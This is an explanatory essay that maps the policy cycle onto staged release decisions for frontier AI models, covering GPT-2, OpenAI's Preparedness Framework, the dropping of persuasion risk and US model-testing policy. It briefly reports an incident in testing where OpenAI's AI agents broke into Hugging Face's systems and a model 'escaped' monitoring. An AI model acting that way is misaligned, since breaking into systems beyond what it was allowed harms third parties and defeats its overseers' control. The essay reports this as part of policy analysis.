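# Lasswell's policy cycle and staged release decisions on frontier AI models

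## What is the policy cycle, and what is a staged AI release?

The policy cycle is a textbook model of how governments make policy. It has five stages: agenda setting, formulation, legitimation, implementation and evaluation. Lessons from evaluation feed back into agenda setting, so textbooks usually draw the model as a circle. According to Public Policy Design's *What does policymaking look like?* (2023), a post on a UK government blog, many British and European Commission documents also include a version of this diagram, because policymakers like to show the public an orderly process.

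In a staged release, the developer of a new artificial intelligence (AI) model opens it to a few users or publishes a weaker version, watches what happens and then decides whether to go further. Private companies make most of these decisions, with no legislature to approve them. It is therefore not obvious that the policy cycle, which describes government policymaking, can help to organise them, and hardly anyone has tried. *AI Governance and the Policymaking Process* (Perry and Uuk, 2019) comes closest, but it applies the cycle to government policy on AI and leaves out company releases. No published work appears to take a model release through all five stages, so any such mapping has to be inferred from the definitions.

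### The five stages

*The six supposed stages of 'the policy cycle'* (Milan, 2014) reproduces Norman Vig and Michael Kraft's short 1984 definitions of the stages. Britain's seat-belt law is a convenient example for illustrating them.

Agenda setting is the stage at which decision-makers come to treat a condition as a problem they must address. People had been dying in car crashes for decades before British politicians began to see seat belt use as a matter for the law. Perry and Uuk use this example to illustrate how advocates can frame a belt requirement as public safety or as paternalism, which affects whether people see it as the government's business.

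In formulation, people set goals, then draft and compare possible rules. A government that wants more drivers to wear seat belts can advertise, require carmakers to fit belts, or fine people who don't wear them. Britain did the first two before the third. People also have to settle details, such as whether the rule covers back seats and what to do about drivers with a medical reason not to wear a belt.

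Legitimation is the stage at which a chosen policy gains formal authority and support, in a democracy usually from a legislature. Vig and Kraft call it "mobilization of support and enactment", and one can happen without the other. Several seat-belt bills failed in Parliament during the 1970s before the requirement became law in the Transport Act 1981.

Implementation puts the adopted policy into practice. From 31 January 1983 the police could act against drivers and front-seat passengers who were not wearing seat belts.

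Policy evaluation means judging a policy by its results after it has taken effect. Parliament had approved the belt requirement for only three years, so its effect on casualties had to be measured before it lapsed. Statisticians found fewer deaths and serious injuries in front seats, but critics replied that belted drivers took more risks and so put pedestrians in more danger. Parliament made the law permanent in 1986. The cycle then began again with the back seat, where adults had to wear belts from 1991.

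Dividing the policy cycle into five stages is a convention. Vig and Kraft had a sixth stage, "policy revision or termination". *Stages Heuristic Model of Public Policymaking*, an American textbook page from Maricopa Community Colleges, also has six, but because it separates problem identification from agenda setting. Hayes (2014), in the teaching site *The Public Policy Cycle*, has five stages, which include budgeting but not legitimation. The binding choice, and the majority behind it, are part of formulation instead. Some versions therefore treat legitimation, the stage that matters most when the policymaker is a private company, as part of another stage.

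### Lasswell's seven functions

The Maricopa page gives the usual account of the model's origin, naming Harold Lasswell as one of the first scholars to describe policymaking in stages and listing the six steps into which those stages have "evolved". Lasswell was an American political scientist and the main founder of the policy sciences, a mid-century attempt to apply all the social sciences to public problems. His scheme is connected to the six-step model but differs from it. In *A Diamond in the Rough*, Weible, Cairney and Yordy (2022) call the standard story a myth with some truth in it and try to recover his original scheme.

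In his 1956 monograph *The Decision Process*, Lasswell set out seven decision functions, which are kinds of activity that every government has to perform somehow. Dunn (2019) explains in *Rediscovering Pragmatism as the Origin of the Policy Sciences* that Lasswell was challenging the habit of describing governments by their legislative, executive and judicial branches. Those labels are a poor guide for comparing countries, since courts and agencies also make rules. Using the functions, a researcher can ask who gathers the information, who makes the rules and who ends them in any system.

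Weible and colleagues match four functions to stages in passing: promotion to agenda setting, prescription to adoption, application to implementation and appraisal to evaluation. The other matches in the table and the judgements of fit are inferences from their definitions and Dunn's.

| Function | What it covers | Nearest stage | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | Gathering, processing and passing on the information that decision-makers need | Agenda setting and formulation | No clean match; every stage needs it |
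| Promotion (also "recommending") | Pressing for a particular decision | Agenda setting | Partial; the pressing goes on through formulation and legitimation |
| Prescription | Enacting a general rule | Legitimation | Good for enactment, poor for winning support |
| Invocation | Setting up enforcement and provisionally holding conduct against the rule | Implementation | No clean match; it falls between legitimation and implementation |
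| Application | Carrying out the rule in actual cases | Implementation | Good |
| Appraisal | Judging the policy and its outcomes | Evaluation | Good |
| Termination | Ending the policy and settling the claims of those whom the ending affects | None | No match unless the cycle has a sixth stage |

Conversely, formulation is a whole stage of the cycle but has no function of its own. Dunn places the work of identifying and assessing alternatives within the intelligence function.

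Two of the mismatches, invocation and termination, bear directly on AI models. Invocation is when someone first says that a general rule applies to a particular case, before anyone has settled the matter. An employee who warns that a new model may have crossed a danger threshold is doing roughly that, and the five-stage cycle has no place for it. Lasswell's termination category would cover the claims of customers who have built on a model that its developer then withdraws, whereas the five-stage cycle can only represent the withdrawal as another pass through its stages.

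Lasswell recognised some logical order among the seven functions but did not require a policy to go through them one after another. Weible and colleagues also say he did not mean them to run in order. On their reading, several organisations can perform the same function, some functions may hardly operate at all in a given field, and bodies outside government can perform them too. Dunn largely agrees, but notes that Lasswell and his long-time collaborator, the lawyer Myres McDougal, did use the term "sequential decision process", and that some steps have to precede others, since a rule must exist before anyone can apply it. Yet Lasswell and McDougal also held that every function needs intelligence, and Lasswell wrote in 1956 that "every agency of government is involved in varying degree with every function". Dunn prefers to picture the process as an electrical circuit, with intelligence at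 the centre and current able to flow forwards, backwards and sideways.

### How the functions became a cycle

Weible and colleagues trace the change to Charles O. Jones, whose 1970 textbook adapted Lasswell's functions and coined the term "policy cycle". The University of Utah's course notes, *Charles O. Jones. An Introduction to the Study of Public Policy*, list the activities Jones used to organize the chapters of one edition: getting problems to government, formulating proposals, legitimating programs, budgeting, implementing, evaluating and resolution. Legitimation, which in the notes includes building majorities and clearing "multiple veto points", has its own chapter. The lecturer warns that the activities follow no particular order and that any one may loop back to any other, which sounds more like Lasswell than like the circle in later textbooks.

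Garry Brewer, a student of Lasswell's, came next. Brewer (1974), in *The Policy Sciences Emerge*, wanted to give shape to a young discipline whose members were unsure what they had in common, and he relabelled the functions as six phases through which a policy passes over time. Howlett, McConnell and Perl, in *Kingdon à la Carte*, explain them:

- Initiation: somebody recognises a problem, with only a vague idea of its nature or its solution.
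- Estimation: analysts work out the risks, costs and benefits of each possible solution and discard the unworkable ones.
- Selection: decision-makers adopt one of the remaining options, a combination of them, or none.
- Implementation, evaluation and termination then follow in that order.

Brewer replaced functions, which are jobs that have to get done somewhere in the system, with phases, which a policy goes through and leaves behind. This brought the model close to the textbook version, which James Anderson's *Public Policy-Making* adopted in 1975. Brewer and Peter deLeon organised their 1983 textbook around the cycle.

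Historians of the field disagree about who introduced the image of an ongoing cycle. Howlett and colleagues credit Brewer and treat Jones's textbook as one of the variants that Brewer's work prompted. But they cite the textbook's 1984 edition. The first edition appeared four years before Brewer's article, so the order that Weible and colleagues give, with Jones first, looks more likely.

Lasswell was partly responsible for the confusion. In his 1971 book *A Pre-View of Policy Sciences*, he had begun to write about the functions as though they came in phases. A sequence was also easier to teach. It resembles the way a sensible person is supposed to make decisions, by defining the problem, comparing solutions, choosing one, acting on it and checking the result. Lasswell was also not the cycle's only source. Weible and colleagues mention Herbert Simon's work on decision-making and David Easton's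 systems theory. Easton pictured politics as a box that takes in demands and puts out policies, whose effects return as new demands. Hayes describes Jones's cycle as a way of opening that box.

The misreading has led Howlett and colleagues to fault Lasswell for putting appraisal after termination, since governments usually evaluate a policy before they end it. This is a fair criticism of a sequence, but it is much weaker if Lasswell wasn't listing the stages in chronological order.

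The stages were already familiar by 1991, when the political scientist Paul Sabatier called for replacing them, mainly because they are not a causal theory (Sabatier, in *Toward Better Theories of the Policy Process*). Most textbooks offer only one tool, but this history provides two for studying release decisions, the cycle and the functions. The cycle is useful for following a single policy from the first complaint to the final evaluation. The functions are better for finding out who, if anyone, does each job in a company or a government.

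### Staged deployment and the case of GPT-2

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models in existence at a given time. The label is relative, so a model can lose it within a few years as more capable ones appear. Staged deployment means making such a model available in steps, to wider groups of users or with more functions each time.

The best-known early example is GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI announced on 14 February 2019. GPT-2 could continue a text from its opening line, often for several coherent paragraphs, which was new at the time. OpenAI had trained it in four sizes. The company published only the smallest at first, citing the danger that people would use the largest to produce deceptive or abusive text in bulk, and released the others over the following nine months. The sizes below are counts of parameters, the numbers that training adjusts.

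| Date of release (2019) | Size of the version released |
|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million parameters |
| May | 355 million |
| 20 August | 774 million |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion |

(OpenAI at first gave the two smallest as 117 and 345 million and later corrected the figures.)

Between releases, OpenAI shared the larger versions with outside research groups, who studied how convincing readers found the text, whether software could detect it and how people might misuse it. In August 2019, before OpenAI had released the full-size model, two students at Brown University published their own copy of it. When OpenAI released the 1.5-billion-parameter version in November, it reported no strong evidence of misuse so far.

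That finding fits two explanations equally well. The delay may have given people time to prepare, or the danger may have been small all along, as many researchers said when they criticised the decision in February. We can't tell which is right because nobody released an identical model all at once for comparison.

The stages of GPT-2's release also differed from those of most later staged deployments. OpenAI published four separate models of increasing strength as files that anyone could download and keep, so it could withhold the next model but could not take back one it had already released. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can instead widen access to a single model in stages, and can narrow it again.

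### Release rules and release decisions

In 2019, OpenAI had at least two kinds of question to decide. The general question was under what conditions a company should hold back a language model, and the particular one was whether to release the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 in August. An answer to the general question is a release rule, a standing rule about when developers may release models. It can be a law or a safety framework, which is a developer's published set of rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. A release decision concerns one particular model, and a developer may make it with or without a release rule. OpenAI had announced a plan to release GPT-2 in stages but had not published a safety framework, so it made its 2019 release decisions without a standing rule.

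Both a rule and a single release decision can go through the cycle. For a rule, agenda setting means that people come to see some capability, such as help with making weapons, as a problem that needs a rule. Implementation means applying the rule to every new model, and evaluation means checking after some years whether the rule did any good. For a release decision, the agenda item is a finished model with a set of test results, formulation means comparing ways to release it, and the whole cycle may take a few weeks. Each release decision made under a rule is also part of that rule's implementation.

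Lasswell's vocabulary already contains this division. In Dunn's summary, prescription makes general rules, while invocation and application bring them to bear on conduct. In the seat-belt case, Parliament makes the rule by passing an Act, and a constable applies it by stopping one car.

A single fine is not a policy, so the comparison raises the question of why a single release should count as one. Part of the answer is scale, since one release can reach millions of people. Another part is that a release is rarely one decision. Dunn makes the same point about policies with an example from Chester Barnard, a telephone executive who wrote about management. Barnard estimated that moving one telephone pole across a street took perhaps 10,000 decisions by 100 men at 15 places. A release also involves many choices, about users, prices, safeguards and dates, and it seems reasonable to apply the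 cycle to them together rather than to each one separately.

### Two meanings of "evaluation"

AI developers and policy scholars use the word "evaluation" for work at opposite ends of the process. Developers mean model evaluation, which is testing, mostly before release, what an AI model can do or tends to do. For example, they might test whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Policy scholars mean judging a policy by its results after it has taken effect. In car safety, a laboratory crash test would be evaluation in the developers' sense, whereas policy scholars would look at casualty figures three years after a safety law took effect.

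The closest equivalent to model evaluation in the policy literature is Brewer's estimation phase, in which analysts work out risks and benefits before anyone makes a decision. Lasswell would have classed this work as intelligence. The word "appraisal" is also ambiguous. Lasswell uses it for judgement after the fact, but in the official British cycle that Public Policy Design reproduces (rationale, objectives, appraisal, monitoring, evaluation, feedback), appraisal comes early and evaluation is a separate, later step.

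A company can therefore publish hundreds of pages of model evaluations without evaluating any of its release policies in the sense policy scholars use. Even excellent tests of a model cannot show whether holding it back for six months prevented any harm.

Staged deployment blurs the line between policy evaluation and policy formulation a little. Outside groups studied the GPT-2 versions already in circulation, and their findings served both to evaluate the earlier releases and to formulate the next one by testing what to expect from it.

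### The cycle applied to government AI policy

Perry and Uuk published their essay in May 2019, the same month OpenAI released the second version of GPT-2. They complained that researchers on AI risk kept proposing policies without asking how policies get made. So they went through the process in five steps (problem identification and agenda setting, formulation, adoption, implementation, and evaluation) and raised questions for people who wanted governments to reduce catastrophic risks from AI.

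Much of the essay concerns the early steps. An issue needs a focusing event to win attention, such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo's victory over the champion Lee Sedol, which Perry and Uuk compare to the shock of Sputnik. The issue also needs effective framing. Campaigners against autonomous weapons got little notice when they talked about "armed quadcopters" and a great deal when they talked about "slaughterbots". Finally, it needs people who care, and Perry and Uuk suspected that AI risk was too remote and abstract for many people to care about. On implementation, they stress money, staff, will and clear goals. On evaluation, they distinguish outputs, such as a dam, from outcomes, such as what the dam does for society. They also warn that officials may obstruct a study that could embarrass them, and there is no obvious reason to expect a company's managers to act differently.

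Perry and Uuk's version of the cycle has an adoption stage in place of the legitimation stage found in other versions. At this stage, decision-makers choose an option that adopts, modifies or abandons a policy. Perry and Uuk explain adoption mainly through advocacy coalitions, which are alliances of officials, campaigners and experts who share basic beliefs and work together for years to get the policies they want. They note that there may be little left to decide by the formal vote because of earlier bargaining.

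Perry and Uuk mention companies only briefly. They include them among the groups that a policy might target, and also present them as opponents, suggesting that some large AI firms dismissed worries about superintelligence out of self-interest, much as tobacco firms had fought research on cancer. In one parenthesis they allow that safety standards might take the form of voluntary self-regulation by the industry, but they do not develop the idea or discuss decisions to release a model. This omission follows from how they define policy. They write that policies "must be implemented into the legal statutes of government in order to work", and on that view a company's own release rule is not yet a policy. They are open about other limits. The essay is about federal republics and leaves international governance aside, and it acknowledges that critics such as Sabatier reject the stages.

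For a government, the choice between the terms "adoption" and "legitimation" makes little practical difference, because the vote that adopts a law also gives it authority. A company can adopt a release rule with its chief executive's signature, but that signature alone does not provide the support or the accepted right to decide that legitimation requires.

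## How does a risk get onto the agenda of a lab or a government?

Before a legislature can vote on a rule or a chief executive can sign one, somebody in power has to treat the danger as a matter for decision. Most dangers never get that far. Perry and Uuk give three conditions for a government to take up a problem: the public or some group finds it intolerable, the government can do something about it, and people generally accept that it is the government's business. These conditions help explain why a problem stays off the agenda for years, but not why it gets on in a particular month, which is what the American political scientist John Kingdon wanted to know.

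### Kingdon's three streams

In the late 1970s Kingdon interviewed officials, lobbyists and researchers in Washington about health and transport policy. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) he described three mostly independent streams of activity that run through government at the same time.

The problem stream contains the conditions that people want officials to notice. Officials learn about them from indicators, such as a count of road deaths, from focusing events, such as the collapse of a bridge, and from complaints about existing programmes. Somebody has to interpret the indicators, and Perry and Uuk point out that people also use statistics to justify positions they already hold. They add that the way a problem is described can determine the remedy. A city that treats disabled people's difficulty in getting around as a transport problem can buy some special vans,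 but if it treats the difficulty as a civil rights problem, it may have to rebuild its buses and subways.

The policy stream contains proposals that specialists in universities, agencies and pressure groups work on for years. The proposals that survive tend to look workable, affordable and acceptable. A specialist often has a favourite proposal long before there is a problem to attach it to.

The politics stream includes the public mood, election results, lobbying and changes of personnel. A new minister may take up a subject that the last one ignored, even though the problem is no worse and the proposals are the same.

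A policy window opens when a problem becomes pressing or the politics shift. People whom Kingdon calls policy entrepreneurs then have to attach a ready proposal to the problem while politicians are willing to act. They have to be quick, because officials soon turn to something else. Kingdon also distinguishes the governmental agenda, which is everything officials are paying attention to, from the decision agenda, the short list of subjects about to get a decision. A problem or a change in politics alone can put a subject on the governmental agenda, but the subject rarely reaches the decision agenda until the three streams of problems, proposals and politics meet.

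Kingdon was writing about the federal government, so applying his streams to a company is an inference, but the parallels are fairly close. A developer learns of problems from test results and incidents. Its proposals are the tests and safeguards that its engineers know how to build. Its politics involve rivals, customers, investors, staff and regulators, but no voters.

### How OpenAI decides which dangers to track

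A safety framework is the nearest thing a developer has to a written agenda, because it lists the dangers for which the company tests its models. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls them Tracked Categories. A danger has to meet five criteria to become one:

- **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a route from the AI capability to severe harm.
- **Measurable:** tests exist, or OpenAI can build them, that closely track the potential for that harm.
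- **Severe:** the harm could mean death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.
- **Net new:** nobody could have caused the harm at that scale or cost with the tools of 2021.
- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to remedy it.

Dangers that don't meet OpenAI's criteria for tracking may become Research Categories, which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. Kingdon observed that officials tend to neglect a problem when nobody has a workable proposal for it. OpenAI's requirement that a risk be measurable turns a similar pattern into a rule, because it rules out tracking a danger that nobody has a workable way to test. OpenAI moved nuclear weapons to the research list in 2025 partly because it cannot fully study them without classified information.

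Only insiders can change OpenAI's list of dangers. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI leaders, reviews proposed changes and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, then decides on the changes, and can also do so without the group. The board can reverse a decision. OpenAI takes advice from academics, industry bodies and the US government where it thinks this appropriate, but they cannot add a danger or veto a removal.

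The staff who assess risks matter too, and in August 2026 outsiders disagreed about whether OpenAI still had a team for this. The Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded its preparedness team in July. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI disputed this and said the team remained.

### The removal of persuasion

In December 2023, OpenAI began tracking four categories of risk: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, model autonomy and persuasion. Persuasion meant a model's ability to change what people believe and do. At the "critical" level, a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own natural interest. OpenAI dropped persuasion as a tracked category on 15 April 2025.

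OpenAI gave two main reasons for replacing its persuasion category. It said that many of the problems with AI persuasion need solutions across society, such as laws requiring labels that show where content came from, and that the category did not fit its new criteria. It did not specify which criterion persuasion failed. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) lists what would replace the category: OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, a restriction on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse, including covert influence operations.

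Under the 2023 rules, OpenAI would not release a model that scored above "medium" on any tracked danger once safeguards were in place. In 2024 it rated its o1 model "medium" on persuasion, the highest score that allowed release. After the April 2025 change, no persuasion score could block a release under the framework.

*OpenAI updated its safety framework* (Goldman and Kahn, 2025) reports several critics' objections to OpenAI's decision to downgrade the danger of persuasion. Oren Etzioni, who founded an organisation that detects manipulated media, thought the decision was a mistake while models were becoming more persuasive, and wondered whether OpenAI was chasing revenue. Courtney Radsch, a technology policy researcher, argued that the decision ignored context, since persuasion could be an existential danger to children, to people who know little about AI, or in authoritarian states and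 societies. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology worried about a pattern in which companies stop prioritising a risk just as their models come close to posing it.

An AI safety researcher outside OpenAI, who asked Goldman and Kahn for anonymity, defended the change. He said persuasion is hard to test before release and is a vaguer risk than a model helping with a weapon or a cyberattack. His argument has some merit, because a covert campaign needs accounts, an audience and time, none of which exist in a laboratory. A company that monitors its users may catch a campaign that no earlier test would have predicted. But monitoring starts after people have the model, so it can only supplement a test used to decide whether to release it.

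The writer Zvi Mowshowitz made a more technical objection in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*. He inferred that persuasion had failed the "instantaneous or irremediable" criterion, which he traces to Meta's framework. He accepted the criterion's purpose, since people can often deal with a harm after it starts. But victims of persuasion may not want to undo the harm, because a sufficiently persuasive model could convince them that nothing was wrong. He also asked why persuasion was not even a Research Category, where OpenAI had put other dangers that it could not yet measure. The company's published reasons don't explain this. Difficulty of measurement would justify moving persuasion to the research list, as with nuclear weapons, but not dropping it.

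Persuasion has since returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), which explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the European Union. The framework covers "harmful manipulation", including election interference. The most likely reason for the return is that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI lists harmful manipulation among the risks that developers must assess.

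| Danger | December 2023 | April 2025 | Legal framework, May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking | Tracked | Tracked | Covered, with three risk tiers |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked | Covered, with three risk tiers |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research only | Covered, but the tiers describe biological and chemical threats |
| Model autonomy | Tracked | Self-improvement tracked; other parts research only | Covered as "loss of control", with three tiers, mostly exploratory |
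| Persuasion | Tracked | Neither | Covered as "harmful manipulation", with no defined tiers |

OpenAI describes its approach to manipulation as exploratory and still prefers monitoring after release to testing before it. The law has therefore put the subject back on the company's agenda without requiring it to say how much persuasive power would be too much. OpenAI also still uses its Preparedness Framework alongside the legal one, and was applying it on 1 September 2026, when its *Path to Astra* announced that the Astra model had reached the "critical" threshold for hacking.

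### What evidence makes a company change its rules

OpenAI's policy is to review its tracked categories periodically, or when it learns something significant. The 2025 revision removed persuasion from these categories, though no accident had preceded the change. The company attributed the revision to experience, faster releases and the approach of more capable models.

In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026), OpenAI cited two developments behind the next revision, which extended the framework. The first was early evidence about Astra's hacking ability, and the second was an incident during testing in which OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run.

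The usefulness of a list of tracked dangers depends on how well the company guesses which models might have them. Hacking was already on OpenAI's list before the incident, but the company had concentrated its monitoring on the training runs and internal uses it considered most dangerous. It was not monitoring the model that escaped because it had underestimated what that model could do, as its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged in Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

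### How model testing reached the US government's agenda

The American government's route to model testing also ran through hacking. The main events came in this order:

- **10 December 2025:** OpenAI warned that its coming models would probably pose a "high" cybersecurity risk. Its evidence, in Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025), included scores on an exercise in breaking into prepared computer systems. GPT-5 had scored 27% in August, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November.
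- **April 2026:** Anthropic, a rival developer, announced a leap in hacking ability in its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, and gave access only to selected organisations.
- **May 2026:** The Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.
- **2 June 2026:** President Trump signed an executive order that called for voluntary tests of models' hacking ability.
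- **July 2026:** News broke of AI agents breaking into real companies, including Hugging Face.
- **Early August 2026:** The White House completed its testing framework, within the deadline set in June.

The June order came before the reports of the break-ins, so those reports cannot have prompted it, even though news of the finished framework arrived just after news of the agents. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, mentions both the agents and the framework but traces the framework to the order.

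The influence of Mythos Preview is harder to judge. The timing and subject are consistent with it, and the change of policy was large. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* contrasts the May agreements with the administration's earlier preference for rapid innovation without guardrails. But the Commerce Department gave more general reasons. Chris Fall, the director of its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, spoke of understanding "frontier AI and its national security implications". The department linked the renegotiated agreements to the president's AI action plan of July 2025, nine months before Mythos Preview. This is only weak evidence against Mythos Preview as the cause, since a department that has changed course may prefer to describe the change as continuity.

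Threats to payment rails, the systems banks use to send one another money, helped trigger Treasury secretary Scott Bessent's worries about AI (Mueller, 2026, *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent's AI worries*). Advanced models had made banks more afraid of an outage that would stop them from sending money. The banks' fears gave a technical finding the kind of framing that Perry and Uuk describe, because they connected a model's score on a hacking exercise, which means little to a finance minister, to a payments outage, which is plainly the Treasury's business.

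In Kingdon's terms, the proposal had been ready for some time. The testing body began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and made its first agreements with developers in 2024. The Trump administration renamed it, and observers expected it to shift from safety to speeding up AI, but it kept testing models. When hacking became an urgent problem in the spring of 2026, officials could extend an existing arrangement instead of inventing one, which may be why they acted within weeks. Kingdon's account fits these events well, but it would fit most decisions in hindsight, since one can nearly always find a problem, an old proposal and a change in the political mood.

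### Who defines the problem

Most of the indicators in this sequence came from the companies that build the models. OpenAI supplied the December test scores, and Anthropic supplied the April warning. In August, OpenAI said publicly that it could not rule out critical hacking ability in Astra. An official who wants to know what an unreleased model can do generally has to ask its maker, whereas a road safety department counts crashes itself.

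Developers supply proposals as well. OpenAI has published a cybersecurity plan that recommends giving trusted users wider access to defensive AI tools, which OpenAI itself supplies. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) for slower progress and for embedded evaluators, outside examiners who work within a company with access like an employee's. Kingdon's policy entrepreneurs normally attach their proposals to problems that other people have documented, whereas a developer can document a problem and propose a solution in the same week.

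Critics say that this lets companies decide what counts as a danger. Amodei acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings have brought accusations of hype and of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. The way people frame a danger can change a government's approach. *Generative AI, generating crisis* (Cheung, 2025) found that Britain changed its approach to AI in response to a perceived crisis after the release of prominent generative models in 2022 and 2023. Cheung treats the power to set the agenda on digital technology as a distinct kind of power. In the British case, companies shared that power with academics and campaigners, who were giving similar warnings.

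The treatment of hacking and persuasion offers some support for the critics. OpenAI kept publishing scores for hacking, and the US government built a testing framework around it. OpenAI stopped scoring persuasion as a tracked danger, and the June order did not address it. Officials looking for a number to justify action therefore had much more to cite on hacking than on persuasion. This does not prove that the scores influenced policy, because governments have their own reasons to fear hacking, and federal tests of political persuasion would raise awkward questions about free speech.

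The companies' best reply is that nobody else has the same access to their models. Without Anthropic's own tests, the government might have learned about Mythos Preview's abilities only after criminals had them. Disclosure can also burden a company. OpenAI reported delays to its research and estimated that its new monitoring takes about 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors. Those burdens suggest that not every warning is advertising, although warning that a model is dangerously capable also promotes its capabilities.

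In November 2026, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that four outside organisations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, were starting assessments inside the company.

The access argument is sound for measuring a model before release, but it doesn't entitle developers to choose what to measure. A legislature can decide, without seeing a model, that companies must test whether it can manipulate voters. Once a model is on sale, researchers can run the tests themselves. Goldman and Kahn, for example, mention researchers at Cornell and MIT who found that conversations with a chatbot could lead people to question conspiracy theories.

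### Did public concern reach either agenda?

Americans were worried about AI well before the government turned to testing in 2026. Pew surveys since 2023 had found about half of them more concerned than excited about AI, while federal policy moved first towards oversight and then away from it. This concern may have made testing easier to defend, but it does not explain the timing.

By September the subject was at least on the governmental agenda. Democrats and Republicans both raised anxieties about AI when Bessent testified to the House Financial Services Committee on 15 September, with protesters present and midterm elections approaching (Williams, 2026, *Amid protesters and a midterm, AI dominates Bessent hearing*). Two weeks later, amid growing calls for regulation, the White House announced a safety pact with AI companies. PYMNTS's *AI Giants Sign Safety Pact With No Teeth* (2026) reports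 that the pact left enforcement to the companies. The testing the government had arranged by then still focused mainly on hacking and national security.

Public concern has even less of a formal route into a company. It is not among OpenAI's five criteria, and the outside advice OpenAI lists comes from experts, industry and government. Amodei writes that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would give more time for public debate. But the two developments he credits with changing his mind are AI's growing role in building its successors and the Hugging Face incident.

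European law is the clearest way for voters to influence which risks a company lists. In April 2025, as OpenAI was dropping persuasion from its list, some members of the European Parliament complained that the latest draft of the EU code would make testing for disinformation and threats to democracy voluntary, Goldman and Kahn report. The final code, published that July, named harmful manipulation as a risk to assess. Their complaint may not have been decisive, but elected politicians had pressed for the subject to be covered, and within a year or so OpenAI had listed it again.

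## How are release rules and release options drawn up?

After a company lists hacking as a danger, someone still has to write down how much hacking ability is too much, how staff would recognise it and what the company would do next. In the policy cycle, this work is called formulation. AI developers do it twice, first when they draft a general rule in a safety framework and again when they compare the ways they could release each new model.

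### From a threat scenario to safeguards

Most safety frameworks rest on if-then promises. If tests show that a model has some dangerous ability, the developer must have certain safeguards working before going further. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) calls the "if" half a key risk indicator, a measurable sign of how large the risk is. It calls the "then" half a key control indicator, a measurable sign of how well the safeguards work. A good framework also explains why meeting the key control indicator keeps the remaining risk acceptable.

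OpenAI's "critical" threshold for hacking is worth examining in full because a model crossed it in 2026. The wording comes from the April 2025 version of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI applied to its Astra model.

OpenAI starts with a threat scenario, an account of how a model's ability could lead to severe harm. In one scenario, a model can find and exploit flaws in practically any software, so a single attacker could use it to break into military or industrial systems, or into OpenAI itself. OpenAI worries most about new kinds of attack, such as those using zero-day flaws, which the software's makers do not yet know about.

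OpenAI's "critical" capability threshold restates that story as a description of what a model can do. A model with the right tools crosses the threshold if, without human help, it can find zero-day flaws and build working exploits for them "of all severity levels in many hardened real-world critical systems". It also crosses the threshold if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target when given only a general goal. The lower threshold, "high", covers models that automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or the discovery of useful flaws. The definition of "critical" gives no number for "many", so someone has to decide how many systems are enough.

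OpenAI next runs automated tests on every model the framework covers, having decided in advance which scores would suggest that a model has crossed a threshold. Its Safety Advisory Group can then ask for a "deep dive", such as having human experts try to draw out the model's full abilities. Testers use a version that rarely refuses and give it the best tools available, since a determined attacker would do the same. Even so, OpenAI treats the result as a lower bound on what the model can do.

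Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working exploits. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws in V8, Chrome's JavaScript engine, that had become public more recently. Astra did much better on this version than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-day flaws that nobody had deliberately included. In expert-led testing, Astra also built one attack that took over a computer when its browser opened a certain file, and another that gave an ordinary user full control of a well-defended operating system.

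In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said only that it could not rule out the critical level. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met that level. The evidence for exceptional hacking ability is strong, but the threshold refers to many critical systems, and OpenAI's published examples were browsers and an operating system. OpenAI was therefore also judging that these examples could represent the other systems.

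The safeguards were the least finished part. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards a critical model would need. It promised to halt further development of such a model until it had specified them, and expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, objected that the sections on safeguards did not specify how sure the company had to be that they worked, and so committed it to little.

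Astra arrived before the update, when most of the framework still dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In the meantime, OpenAI isolated Astra's test environments, monitored all of the model's tool use and paused only the work on Astra that did not yet meet the new controls. OpenAI judged the safeguards sufficient for release on 1 September and released the model two days later.

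OpenAI can argue that it kept its promise, because it announced stricter controls in the same statement in which it admitted its doubts about Astra. But it set the standard, built the safeguards and decided they were good enough within four weeks, so nobody outside could have known beforehand what Astra would have to pass. In one published result, Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests that try to trick a model into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but OpenAI's announcement gave no pass mark.

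### Anthropic's move from checklists to arguments

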